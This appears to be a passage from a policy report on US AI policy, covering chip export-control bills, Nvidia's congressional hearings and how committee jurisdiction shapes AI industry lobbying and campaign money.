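Controls on chips also don't stop a competitor from copying a finished model. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the Commerce Department removed a Biden-era control on exports of model weights in November 2026. The department had already said it wouldn't enforce the larger rule that contained this control, so the immediate effect was small. Stolen weights would let a foreign group use a dangerous model with far less computing power than training it required.

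### The H200 decision

In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The government would take 25% of the revenue, according to The Business Times. The H200 is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and the company now sells an even newer line, Vera Rubin.

The licensing records that Mast released in November show approvals for 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Lau and colleagues note that the Pentagon now classes both as Chinese military companies. Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s to China.

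Officials had tried to reassure critics by promising strict conditions on the sales. But Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, told House investigators that the Commerce Department shared its proposed conditions with the company in early 2026. Nvidia then asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps others for comments. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at Commerce, asked Teter to present the Chinese companies' views on a call with US agencies. The article relies on a summary from the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

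It isn't clear whether the comments led the department to change anything. Regulators often ask a seller whether a rule is workable, but these comments came from the customers whose conduct the conditions were meant to restrict.

The administration opposes some controls but supports others. Trump has repeatedly said that China shouldn't get Blackwell or Vera Rubin chips. In November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for chips in overseas data centres that sell large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Much of the disagreement with Congress is about who sets the controls. The President can tighten or relax Commerce's rules during trade talks, but he couldn't bargain away a ban that Congress had written into law.

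Anthropic has taken the opposite side from Nvidia. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued publicly since early 2025 for keeping the most advanced chips out of China. The company's lobbying reports list the AI OVERWATCH and MATCH Acts but don't show what it asked for on either. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so chip controls could help its business as well as address its stated security concerns.

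### Chip bills in committee

Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on 18 December 2025, soon after the H200 decision. His original bill would have required BIS to send House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking each application for a licence to sell advanced chips to China, Russia and several other countries, at least 30 days before approving it. BIS would also have had to certify that the buyer wouldn't support its country's military or intelligence services. Congress could then have blocked the sale by passing a joint resolution.

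In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* (2025), Mast compared this to the way Congress reviews arms sales. The power is limited because the President can veto a joint resolution. If the administration wanted a sale to go ahead, Congress would probably have needed two-thirds of each chamber to stop it within 30 days. The certifications were more useful, because they would have shown both committees who was buying the chips and why BIS thought the sale was safe.

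The committee approved the bill on 21 January 2026 by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present. Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) reports that by then the bill also included a two-year ban on selling Blackwell chips to China. The Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove's *Mast bill to expand chips oversight advances in House* (2026) says that she and Gregory Meeks, the committee's top Democrat, supported the bill after members added the ban. The ban was arguably the stronger part of the bill because it didn't depend on Congress overriding the President later.

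The vote was lopsided even though the White House was, according to Roll Call (2026), a prominent opponent of the policy. Trump's supporters had also attacked the bill, saying it undermined his authority. Advocacy groups urged members to approve it. One of them, FDD Action, published *Support AI Overwatch Act, Other Key National Security Bills at HFAC Markup* (2026) on the morning of the vote.

On 22 April Foreign Affairs took up 22 more bills and approved them all. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) shows that many dealt with enforcing export controls. Members voted 44–0 to give the government ten years to bring export control cases, 43–1 to reward whistleblowers and 41–3 to station more export officers abroad. They also voted 43–0 for a bill to stop foreign adversaries from extracting key features of closed American AI models, which appears to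 cover distillation.

One of the less popular bills, which would restrict exports of sensitive information on synthetic biology to certain foreign entities, passed 30–14. It relates more directly to engineered pathogens than most chip bills do. The MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking machines, passed 36–8.

| Bill | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act (H.R. 6875) | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and limit Chinese AI companies' remote access to advanced chips | Approved for the NDAA package |
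| Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447) | Have Commerce require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Approved for the NDAA package |
| MATCH Act (H.R. 8170, S. 4281) | Tighten limits on chip-making tools for China, first through talks with allies and then by applying US controls abroad | Approved for the NDAA package |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let Commerce require licences for risky remote use of controlled chips | Passed by the House |
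| SAFE Chips Act | Deny licences for chips stronger than those already permitted for at least 30 months | Introduced in the Senate in December 2025 |
| GAIN AI Act | Give US buyers priority over Chinese ones | Left out of the previous year's NDAA |

### Getting the bills into the NDAA

In 2025, supporters of chip controls failed to keep the GAIN AI Act in the defence bill. Nvidia led the lobbying campaign to remove it, with White House support. Supporters of preemption also failed to get their provision into the bill.

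Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican who sponsored the GAIN AI Act, told Huang at the December 2026 hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it. That figure seems high for a single bill. The most Nvidia has spent on lobbying in one quarter is $2.15 million, across all subjects, so Banks may have meant all its lobbying over a longer period. Huang said he didn't know the details of the bill and didn't recall calling it "detrimental" to the United States, though he had called it that to reporters at the Capitol a year earlier.

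Supporters tried again with the fiscal 2027 NDAA, and by July 2026 they were seeking to add three export measures to it. Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing objected to the curbs on those grounds. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

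Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that, as of 23 November, a proposed Senate amendment would have banned exports of some of the most powerful chips, but the House version had nothing comparable. That difference would normally have weakened supporters' position, but the same day Nvidia reinstated Huang, who had resigned 11 days earlier, and Trump's pressure on the board angered members of both parties. House and Senate leaders then approved adding the three bills, and only Scott still had to agree.

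Sponsors who use the NDAA can't avoid the usual committees altogether. The bills needed no separate vote in the Banking Committee, but Scott, its chair, still had to accept them. If he had refused, support from House Foreign Affairs might not have been enough.

The final talks also changed the bills. Lau and colleagues describe a November draft of the AI OVERWATCH Act that permanently banned sales of the most advanced chips. In Eastland's later account, the ban lasts at least 18 months and covers chips at the Blackwell level. That version would mostly write into law a limit Trump already says he supports, and may leave him free to keep licensing the H200. So it would be easier for him to sign, but wouldn't reverse the decision that prompted Mast to write the bill.

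Makers of chip-manufacturing equipment also won a concession. Companies such as the Dutch firm ASML will need American permission to service restricted machines in China, whereas earlier wording would have banned the work. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China.

Nvidia and other companies had argued that the tracking in the Chip Security Act was untested and might not be technically feasible. A few days before Huang's public testimony, Nvidia said some overseas cloud customers would have to use Nvidia software to track the location of their chips. This weakens the argument about feasibility, although software that honest customers install may not stop smugglers.

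The defence package still has to pass both chambers. Negotiators expected to publish it within days of Scott's decision. Eastland notes that the three bills had already come through the talks between the chambers, which is when the White House usually lobbies for last changes. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump would have to accept almost anything in the bill because he wants more defence spending and money for the Iran war. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass as high as 65%. He gave that estimate before news of Scott's approval, so it now looks a little low.

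### Nvidia's week in Congress

House Foreign Affairs and the House select committee on China questioned Huang in private for nearly 12 hours on Tuesday 1 December 2026. They questioned Teter the next day, and Senate Banking questioned Huang in public on Thursday. All three sessions covered how restricted chips reached China and how much Nvidia knew. Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore customer under investigation for smuggling, whose former executive had an undisclosed relationship with Huang.

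The House Foreign Affairs Committee can approve export bills. The House Select Committee on China, chaired by the Michigan Republican John Moolenaar, specialises in investigating the rivalry with Beijing but depends on other committees to advance legislation. Moolenaar cosponsors the AI OVERWATCH Act, and the select committee's *House Committee Passes Legislation Protecting American Technology* (2026) quotes him welcoming the Foreign Affairs vote on it.

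According to Meeks, Huang accepted behind closed doors that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. In his written statement, Huang maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them. Mast accused him of "willful blindness" and said Huang most often answered that he didn't recall or didn't know. The accusation matters legally because export law treats deliberately avoiding the facts as knowing them.

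Teter's interview added to the doubts. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that lawmakers said he contradicted Huang and left them unsure how seriously Nvidia had taken compliance. This evidence is incomplete because it comes from members' remarks to reporters and a committee summary, and Nvidia declined to comment on some of it.

In the Senate, Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, confronted Huang with his claim in a November 2025 interview that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of chips to China. He answered that, based on its investigations at the time, Nvidia hadn't believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports that Teter had put Megaspeed on a list of barred customers in June 2025, five months before the interview, and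 that Huang couldn't recall when he learned of it. Huang did say he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*.

Some of the senators' claims also need to be read with care. According to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Warren said Nvidia had "sold nearly a million advanced chips to China". If she meant the chips in Mast's records, those had been approved, but none had shipped by May.

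Splitting the work between the chambers had some benefits, since the private sessions allowed much longer questioning and the public one put Huang's answers on the record in his own words. But the three sessions examined the seller rather than the regulator. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) report in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that Senate Banking had planned to question Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as well, then dropped him as a witness. That was a serious omission from a hearing on oversight of export controls. The same committee's 2022 hearing on export controls had the head of BIS as its witness.

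House Intelligence was missing too. On 23 November it was still due to take part in Huang's interview, but Republicans had removed it by the 30th. Jim Himes of Connecticut, the committee's senior Democrat, blamed its Republican chair, Rick Crawford of Arkansas. *House Democrats fume as GOP cuts Intelligence Committee out of Jensen Huang* (Solender and Curi, 2026) quotes Himes as saying that the committee's regular intelligence briefings made it "uniquely positioned" to ask how the chips had reached China.

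Himes has a good point, because a member who had read the intelligence on Megaspeed could have compared it with Huang's claim that he was unaware of concerns about the company. Crawford is a cosponsor of the AI OVERWATCH Act, so there is little reason to think he wanted to protect Nvidia. Himes said the committee would pursue the subject next year, so Huang may have to answer many of the same questions again.

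### Armed Services

The Armed Services Committees deal with AI that the military buys or builds. Roger Wicker of Mississippi chairs the Senate committee and Mike Rogers of Alabama chairs the House committee, both until January.

Their most direct action on catastrophic risk concerns nuclear weapons. The Future of Life Institute says the NDAA for fiscal 2025 requires "positive human actions" to deploy them, meaning that a person must actively carry out the decision and a machine can't go ahead just because nobody stopped it. The requirement offers less protection against an AI system that gives commanders a false warning or bad advice, because a person might still take every required step based on wrong information.

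The same law called for a plan to expand the Defense Department's AI workforce so that the department can vet the systems it uses. The House version also directed the department to study, and eventually pilot, an AI-powered programme for military biotechnology. It could help develop vaccines or detect pathogens, but the same tools might help someone design a dangerous organism, so the programme would need its own safeguards.

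Procurement gives these committees some influence over frontier developers. Congress could use the NDAA to bar the Pentagon from buying an untested model, or to decide how far a developer may restrict military use of its products. Anthropic's lobbying on the department's acceptable use policy and "supply chain risk" concerns this kind of question. A procurement rule wouldn't bind a company that refused military contracts, though few large developers would want to give up those contracts.

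The committees may also have more reason than usual to write detailed instructions. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes public disagreement and frustration between Congress and the Pentagon over the past year.

### Intelligence

The Intelligence Committees examine what foreign governments can do with AI and how well American agencies protect their own systems. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, chairs the Senate committee. According to the Future of Life Institute, that committee advanced the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal 2025, which established the AI Security Center within the NSA. Members of House Intelligence have proposed coordinating AI work with Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, the other countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

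These committees have become more important to frontier safety because the NSA's role in it has grown. Trump's June order lets the NSA decide which models the order covers, and the American AI Security Act would have the agency review models before release. The Intelligence Committees would then oversee the people who judge whether a new model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

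There is a good case for using the NSA, since some of these tests require secret knowledge about weapons and enemy methods. But the agency also collects intelligence and could use a flaw it finds in a model for its own operations. A committee overseeing the agency would have to make sure it told the developer about dangerous flaws instead of keeping them secret.

The Intelligence Committees don't automatically get every relevant report. The AI OVERWATCH Act as introduced would give House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking the licence applications and an intelligence assessment of China's chip production, but it doesn't list the Intelligence Committees as recipients. They could still ask the agencies for the same information.

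### Lobbying when the evidence is secret

Secrecy makes this area harder for outsiders to influence. A safety group can read the FRONTIER Act and send an Energy and Commerce aide a better definition of an incident. But if a classified briefing persuades an Intelligence Committee member that the NSA already tests models well enough, the same group may not know which claims it needs to answer. Some large companies have an advantage because they employ staff with security clearances and sell to the agencies, though clearance alone doesn't entitle anyone to see a committee's evidence.

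Advocates can still argue about public matters, such as the agency's budget or whether it should publish summaries of its tests. They can also brief members and suggest questions before a closed session. But they have little chance to correct a misleading answer if nobody releases the transcript.

The private NDAA talks cause a similar problem, even though most of the bill isn't classified. Members may have only a few days to read a very long final text. The change to the MATCH Act's maintenance rules clearly favoured equipment makers, but the public can't see who asked for it. A lobbyist who knows which aide is handling that clause can suggest new wording during the talks, but it is probably too late to do so once the text is published.

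Disclosure forms do little to fill these gaps because they don't list committees. They could also omit Teter's call with the agencies, since a general counsel may spend too little time on lobbying to count as a lobbyist. The public learned of the call only because the House Foreign Affairs Committee chose to release a summary of his testimony.

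## How does the division among committees shape lobbying?

The division among committees leads lobbyists to focus on the few members who control each bill, and on former aides who know those members. It also usually makes a bill easier to stop than to pass, although supporters can sometimes use a second committee to get around the first. Research on other industries shows fairly clearly that lobbyists and donors target members based on their committee seats. There is less evidence on AI companies, and it consists mainly of filings, hires and a few known meetings.

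### Lobbyists follow legislators

Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, studied about 37,000 federal lobbyists active between 1999 and 2008. They couldn't see who met whom, so they counted a lobbyist as connected to a legislator if the lobbyist had donated to that legislator's campaign. They then identified legislators who changed committees from one Congress to the next and checked whether connected lobbyists took up the new committees' subjects.

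Many lobbyists followed the legislators they had ties to when those legislators changed committees. If a member moved from a health committee to a defence committee, for example, lobbyists with ties to that member became more likely to work on defence. The average lobbyist and legislator had 0.16 new subjects in common after the move. Connected pairs had 17% to 77% more, depending on the controls for differences between individuals. The estimates also account for lobbyists who already worked on the legislator's new subject. There was no such pattern when the lobbyist and the legislator had links to opposite parties.

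Clients also paid a larger premium for connections than for expertise. Lobbying reports cost 8% to 10% more when they included a lobbyist connected to a relevant politician, and 3% to 5% more when they included a subject specialist. But connections across party lines were more common among specialists. About 17% of the non-specialists connected to a typical politician came from the other party, and the share was about nine percentage points higher among specialists. Politicians may be more willing to hear from the other side when they need technical advice.

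These results suggest that a lobbyist who knows a new member of House Energy and Commerce will soon start working on AI, but they don't show that the lobbyist will change the member's vote. The study also wouldn't be easy to repeat for frontier models, because companies report lobbying on them under broad headings such as computers and science.

### Donors follow committee seats

In *Money in Exile*, Powell and Grimmer (2016) studied donations to members of Congress who lost their committee seats. Members are "exiled" this way when their party does badly in an election and has to give up places on some committees (Powell 2014). They didn't choose to leave, so a drop in donations probably reflects the lost seat and not a change in the member's interests. Industries the committee oversaw gave less to the exiles and more to new committee members from the other party.

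That could happen again in January. House Republicans are about to become a small minority and will have fewer committee seats, though the eight Republicans already leaving Energy and Commerce may account for some of the seats lost there. If AI companies act like the businesses in the study, they will start donating to the Democrats who take those seats, including some who want tighter regulation.

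Fouirnaies and Hall (2018), in *How Do Interest Groups Seek Access to Committees?*, found similar behaviour in state legislatures, using data from 1988 to 2014 on more than 440,000 pairings of candidates and committees. They compared how donations to legislators changed after they joined a committee with the change for colleagues who hadn't joined. In their 2016 draft, which used a smaller version of the data, joining a committee raised donations from the industry it oversaw by roughly 25%. A simple comparison of members with non-members gives a far larger gap, because legislators whom an industry already supported were more likely to join the committee overseeing it.

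Insurers more than doubled their donations to legislators who joined insurance committees, but general business groups barely changed their donations to legislators who joined business committees. Joining a rules committee, which controls how bills reach the floor, raised donations from all interest groups by about a quarter or more, and gaining the power to assign committee seats raised them by around half. An AI company that behaved the same way in Congress would court party leaders and the House Rules Committee as well as the committees that write AI bills.

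Companies may also seek access in ways that campaign records don't show. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2019) found that the charitable foundations of large corporations gave more in a member's district after the member joined a committee relevant to the company. Many companies cut some political donations after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, but Meli and Gawehns (2025), in *Principled Pragmatism*, found that they still gave relatively more to party leaders and members of influential committees.

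Campaign donations are better evidence of which members a company wants to reach than of what it gets from them, so they do not show that companies buy committees' support. About 95% of publicly traded American firms have never contributed to a campaign, according to Fouirnaies and Hall. *What Drives U.S. Corporate Elites' Campaign Contribution Behavior?* points out that the evidence on access is hard to reconcile with how little corporate political action committees (PACs) spend.

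### Why lobbyists help their allies

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), by Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff, offers an explanation for much of this. In their model, legislators care about more issues than they have the time and staff to work on. A lobbyist provides research, draft language and advice on how colleagues might vote, which lets a legislator do more on an issue. This help only works if the legislator already shares the lobbyist's goal, so lobbyists spend most of their effort on allies.

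The model helps explain why committee seats matter so much. It makes sense for lobbyists to help an ally on Energy and Commerce first, because that member can offer an amendment at the committee's markup. An ally who isn't on the committee can give speeches about frontier AI but can't offer amendments there.

But not all AI lobbying fits the model in which lobbyists help their allies. In December 2025, Jensen Huang met the Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee, including John Kennedy, who was sceptical of his case. That meeting looks more like an attempt at persuasion. The model also doesn't predict which side wins when both help their allies. In their review of lobbying research, Bombardini and Trebbi call fully measuring how much lobbying distorts policy one of the field's most elusive open questions.

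### Where do the companies' filings point?

Lobbying forms don't name committees, but the bills and subjects they list give some idea of which committees were lobbied. Anthropic's report for April to June 2026 lists specific bills, while OpenAI's third-quarter filings describe subjects. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) reports that Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck, an outside firm working for Nvidia, disclosed work on international trade in semiconductors.

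| Company | Bill or subject | Likely House committee | Likely Senate committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI OVERWATCH Act, MATCH Act | Foreign Affairs | Banking |
| Anthropic | NDAA | Armed Services | Armed Services |
| Anthropic | Three bills on AI and the workforce | Education and Workforce | Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions |
| Anthropic | Two bills on AI and children | Energy and Commerce | Commerce or Judiciary |
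| OpenAI | Cybersecurity assessments of frontier models, safety oversight | Energy and Commerce, Science | Commerce |
| OpenAI | Antitrust protection for sharing information | Judiciary | Judiciary |
| Nvidia | Semiconductor trade | Foreign Affairs | Banking |

House Foreign Affairs approved both export bills, so that entry is certain. The other entries are inferences from the committees' usual subjects. For example, Nvidia's lobbyists may also have discussed tariffs, which House Ways and Means and Senate Finance handle.

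The bills Anthropic named in its report relate more clearly to the committees that handle chips than to those that handle model safety. But the list may omit work on safety bills. Sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act three weeks after the reporting period ended, so Anthropic's lobbyists could have spent weeks on the June draft without having a bill number to list.

A narrow safety question can bring in another committee. OpenAI's interest in antitrust is an example, because the Judiciary Committees have a strong claim to jurisdiction over any exception to competition law.

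### Hiring people who know the committees

House Judiciary has had little formal part in the main frontier bills, but Bloomberg Government found that it had been a springboard for the lobbyists who earned the largest share of their revenue from AI in 2025. One of them, E. Stewart Jeffries, spent seven years advising the committee's Republicans on antitrust. All the revenue his firm disclosed in the first three quarters of 2025 came from Google, Amazon, Meta and Uber, which all have an interest in AI. Another, Bob Goodlatte, used to chair the committee.

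Anthropic also recruited former judiciary committee staff. According to the Washington Examiner, its first in-house lobbyist, Rachel Appleton, had been a Democratic counsel on the Senate Judiciary Committee, and another recruit, Mary Croghan, had been a senior Republican aide on a judiciary committee.

One reason is that Bloomberg Government counted AI work very broadly. Goodlatte represents Disney and a publishers' association, which probably care far more about copyright than about rogue AI agents. The other is that former aides know people beyond their old committee. The Future of Life Institute's *Staffer's Guide to AI Policy* (Tsalidis, 2025) lists Marsha Blackburn as chair of Judiciary's technology subcommittee, and she also sits on Senate Commerce. An aide who worked with her on one committee could help a client with a bill before the other.

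Some hires match a company's likely needs more closely than others. OpenAI is a client of DLA Piper, where Tony Samp, the founding director of the Senate AI Caucus, leads the AI practice. The firm also employs Richard Burr, a former chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee. Burr's experience may become more valuable as the NSA takes a larger part in testing models. In June 2026 Nvidia hired Bruce Andrews, a former deputy commerce secretary under Barack Obama, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia gears up its influence in Washington, forming PAC*. The Commerce Department licenses Nvidia's exports, and hiring Andrews also gave the company a senior figure from a Democratic administration five months before the election.

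### Meetings and testimony

Executives have focused on the committees that handle their main concerns. According to the blog Freedom Bunker, Brian Mast, who chairs House Foreign Affairs, hosted a closed-door roundtable with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in March 2025 on subjects including export controls and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. That June, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark urged the House select committee on China to support stronger chip controls. Huang made the opposite case to Senate Banking six months later.

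This shows that both companies had access to people who could affect chip bills, but not that either changed a member's mind. Mast might have invited Amodei because they already agreed.

Advocates sometimes attend the same meetings as industry leaders. Paul Stimers, a lobbyist at Holland & Knight, told Bloomberg Government that he sat alongside Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates at a Senate discussion on AI, convened by Chuck Schumer and Todd Young, while working for the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of the industry. A forum like that gives a small group access to many senators at once, but it can't match the follow-up meetings that a company can afford.

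### Nvidia looks for Democrats

Until recently, Nvidia had little presence in Washington, and Huang had never testified publicly before Congress. Political Wire's *Jensen Huang Has Hired Many Lobbyists to Help Prep* (2026), which quotes the Washington Post, reports that he hired them before his appearances in December. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia specifically sought Democratic lobbyists.

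Bertrand and her co-authors found that lobbyists linked to a party brought in more money when that party held power. Almost no lobbyist can offer Nvidia useful ties to every Democrat who might investigate it. After Trump helped restore Huang to his job, five Democratic senators asked in a joint statement why the President had intervened. They included Elizabeth Warren, Maria Cantwell and Jack Reed, the senior Democrats on the Banking, Commerce and Armed Services committees. In the House, Nvidia may face inquiries from Jim Himes of the Intelligence Committee and Robert Garcia of the Oversight Committee.

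A lobbyist close to Warren might be able to explain what she wants from Nvidia, but could tell the company much less about Himes. So Nvidia needs either many lobbyists or a few with unusually wide contacts. Its search shows where it expects trouble, but doesn't show whether the new hires will help.

### Campaign money

A company generally can't give its own money to a federal candidate, but it can set up a PAC that collects voluntary contributions of up to $5,000 a year from each employee and gives the money to candidates. Nvidia registered one in August 2026, and Anthropic had set one up earlier that year, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Washington Influence With New PAC As AI Regulations Loom*. Both PACs are too new to show whether their giving follows committee assignments. Their donations in early 2027, just after members take their new seats, would be a much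 better test.

PAC money may also be less useful with the new majority. Tom's Hardware reports that more than 270 congressional candidates pledged to refuse corporate PAC money this election cycle, though it isn't clear how many were serious contenders. If a new member of Energy and Commerce has taken the pledge, a company will have to rely on lobbying.

Much larger sums go to groups that run their own advertising. Freedom Bunker says Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, led by Brad Carson, who also runs Americans for Responsible Innovation. In August, Public First Action ran advertisements praising Mast and John Moolenaar, chair of the select committee on China, for supporting chip export controls. Anthropic has said its donations can pay only for public education on AI policy, not election activity.

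This is the clearest known case of AI money promoting members for their work on particular committees. It also fits the idea of helping allies, since Mast had already introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act eight months before the advertisements appeared. The advertisements therefore can't explain why he wrote the bill. They could still encourage him and others to keep supporting controls, but nobody has shown that they did.

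Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, gave about $90.6 million in the same election cycle. More than half went to his America PAC, which mainly supports Republicans. That is far more than Anthropic gave to Public First Action, but it is little evidence of how committees shape lobbying, because America PAC backs the party generally and Musk has many other interests.

Financial ties are also a poor guide to how a member will act. *The Democrats' New AI Panel Is Led by Big Tech Allies* (Shaw and Moore, 2025) criticised the leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI for their links to the industry. Among current House Democrats, Zoe Lofgren had received the second-largest total from internet companies over her career. But her district includes part of Silicon Valley, so many of those donors may be people she represents. Josh Gottheimer owned technology stock worth up to tens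 of millions of dollars. Eleven months later, he introduced the American AI Security Act, which would require reviews of new models.

### Who needs a law, and who needs to stop one?

Most of the groups lobbying on frontier AI want Congress to pass some things and block others.

| Group | Wants Congress to pass | Wants Congress to block |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google and others that want one national standard | Preemption of state AI laws | Rules stricter than the state laws they would replace |
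| Nvidia | Little that is urgent | New limits on chip exports |
| Anthropic | Limits on chip exports | Preemption with no federal safety rules |
| Safety groups | Mandatory testing, audits and incident reports | Preemption that weakens state safety laws |
| State lawmakers who regulate AI | Little that is urgent | Preemption |

Stopping a bill is usually easier than passing one. A preemption bill needs the approval of a House committee, a House majority, a Senate committee, 60 senators and the President. If each of these five had an 80% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that all five would agree would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. These figures are illustrative, and the actual decisions are linked, because a compromise that satisfied Cantwell would probably bring other Democratic senators with it. But the example shows why opponents of a popular bill, who need only one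 of the five to refuse, can still expect to win.

Extra committees make a House bill harder to pass, but less than one might expect from their number, because normally only the primary committee's chair can hold the bill indefinitely. Other committees can cause shorter delays, which still help opponents because a delay late in a two-year Congress may be enough to kill a bill.

Nvidia gains the most from delay. In 2025 it helped keep the GAIN AI Act out of the NDAA. Even if Congress had passed a similar law a year later, Nvidia would have had a year in which to sell H200 chips in China. Advanced chips also go out of date quickly, so a temporary victory can cover much of a product's most profitable period. (Nvidia got less from this one than it might have hoped, since it later stopped selling the chips to China.)

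Delay hurts companies that want preemption, because every year without a federal law gives states time to pass more of their own. These companies also have to decide how much federal regulation they would accept in exchange. A company may strongly want preemption and still prefer no bill to one with strict testing and a broad duty of care. In that case, it will lobby for the bill while trying to remove or weaken those requirements.

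Safety groups can't rely on blocking bills either. Defeating preemption protects existing state laws, but developers keep releasing more capable models, and no federal law requires anyone to test them before release.

Committee boundaries also limit which deals are possible. Energy and Commerce and Senate Commerce have the main claim to jurisdiction over both preemption and safety duties for developers, so their members can trade one for the other in a single bill. Chip export controls belong to different committees, so if Anthropic wanted to offer support for preemption in exchange for tighter controls, it would need party leaders to arrange the deal or a package like the NDAA that covers both.

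### When several committees help supporters

A bill is more likely to pass when its supporters can try more than one route, because an opponent has to block all of them. If two independent routes each had a one-in-three chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be five in nine, or about 56%.

Supporters of chip controls benefited from the division among committees. Mast's committee approved their bills by large margins, and when those bills didn't become law on their own, supporters could try again through the NDAA. Both routes needed the agreement of Tim Scott of Senate Banking, but the defence bill forced him to decide by a deadline, whereas he could have ignored the separate bills without explaining himself.

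Safety advocates also have several routes, because relevant bills are before at least four House committees. A developer that opposed all of these bills would need to lobby each committee. The bills would create very different laws, though. The Science Committee's bill on CAISI is the furthest along but places no duties on developers, so advocates who work only on the bill that is easiest to pass might end up with weaker rules than the other bills would set.

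Critics of a company have a bigger advantage in investigations than in legislation, because each committee can investigate without the others' agreement. The division among committees therefore exposes Nvidia to more inquiries, even though it protects the company from new laws. Huang answered questions from two House committees and one Senate committee within three days. Persuading any one chair to drop the matter wouldn't have stopped the others, and Himes wants to continue next year.

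### Small groups have to choose

A large company can afford to follow all these committees. Anthropic assigned seven of its own lobbyists to its general AI lobbying entries, and it has hired outside firms with ties to each party. Nvidia has five outside firms. If a clause moves from one committee to another, each company can send a lobbyist who already knows the second committee.

Tsalidis's guide covers 15 House and Senate committees that have some role in AI policy. Their chairs and senior minority members account for 30 offices, before counting subcommittees and party leaders. A nonprofit with two lobbyists can visit all 30 but is unlikely to build a close relationship with more than a few.

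Which committee an advocacy group should lobby depends on what it wants. One that cares most about mandatory testing should probably start with Frank Pallone's staff on Energy and Commerce and the Democrats on Senate Commerce. One that wants a stronger CAISI could focus on the Science Committee and the appropriators who set CAISI's budget. If a sponsor then redrafts the bill, or negotiators move it into the NDAA, the group may have spent a year building relationships with aides who no longer handle it, though a company loses less from such a change.

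Small groups can compensate for their size. A short guide like the Future of Life Institute's takes about as much work to write for 15 committees as for one, and it saves busy staff time. Groups can also act together outside Congress. In November, Carson and 14 other security and AI policy figures asked the Justice Department to investigate what Nvidia knew about chip smuggling, according to HeadTopics' *Congress moves to scrutinize Nvidia, AI safety after midterms shift Washington mood*. If members do seek experts from across party lines, a group that understands model testing may be heard by offices where it has no allies.

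The election may have helped as well. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action told HeadTopics, "We feel empowered and emboldened." Many new committee members will arrive without settled views on frontier AI, so an early and useful briefing could influence them greatly. Some will already have connections to lobbyists, though. Bertrand and her co-authors found that lobbyists who had donated to newly elected members' campaigns tended to take up those members' committee subjects straight away.

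The safety side also has corporate money. Carson runs a safety group that lobbies Congress and another group that has received $40 million from Anthropic. That money can draw attention to chip controls or safety rules in many districts at once, which a two-person lobbying team could not do. It also gives opponents a reason to ask whether safety advocates speak for the public or for one of the companies they want to regulate.

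## Would a single committee on AI work better?

A single committee would probably improve Congress's knowledge of AI, but it probably wouldn't have produced a frontier AI law by now. The main bills of 2026 stalled because of disagreements over their content, President Trump's resistance and a lack of time, and a new committee would have faced the same problems. Several supporters of a single committee would also leave decisions on bills with the existing committees.

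### What informal groups have produced

Since 2023, members have set up four informal groups to work on AI across committee boundaries. None of them could issue a subpoena, hold a markup or send a bill to the floor.

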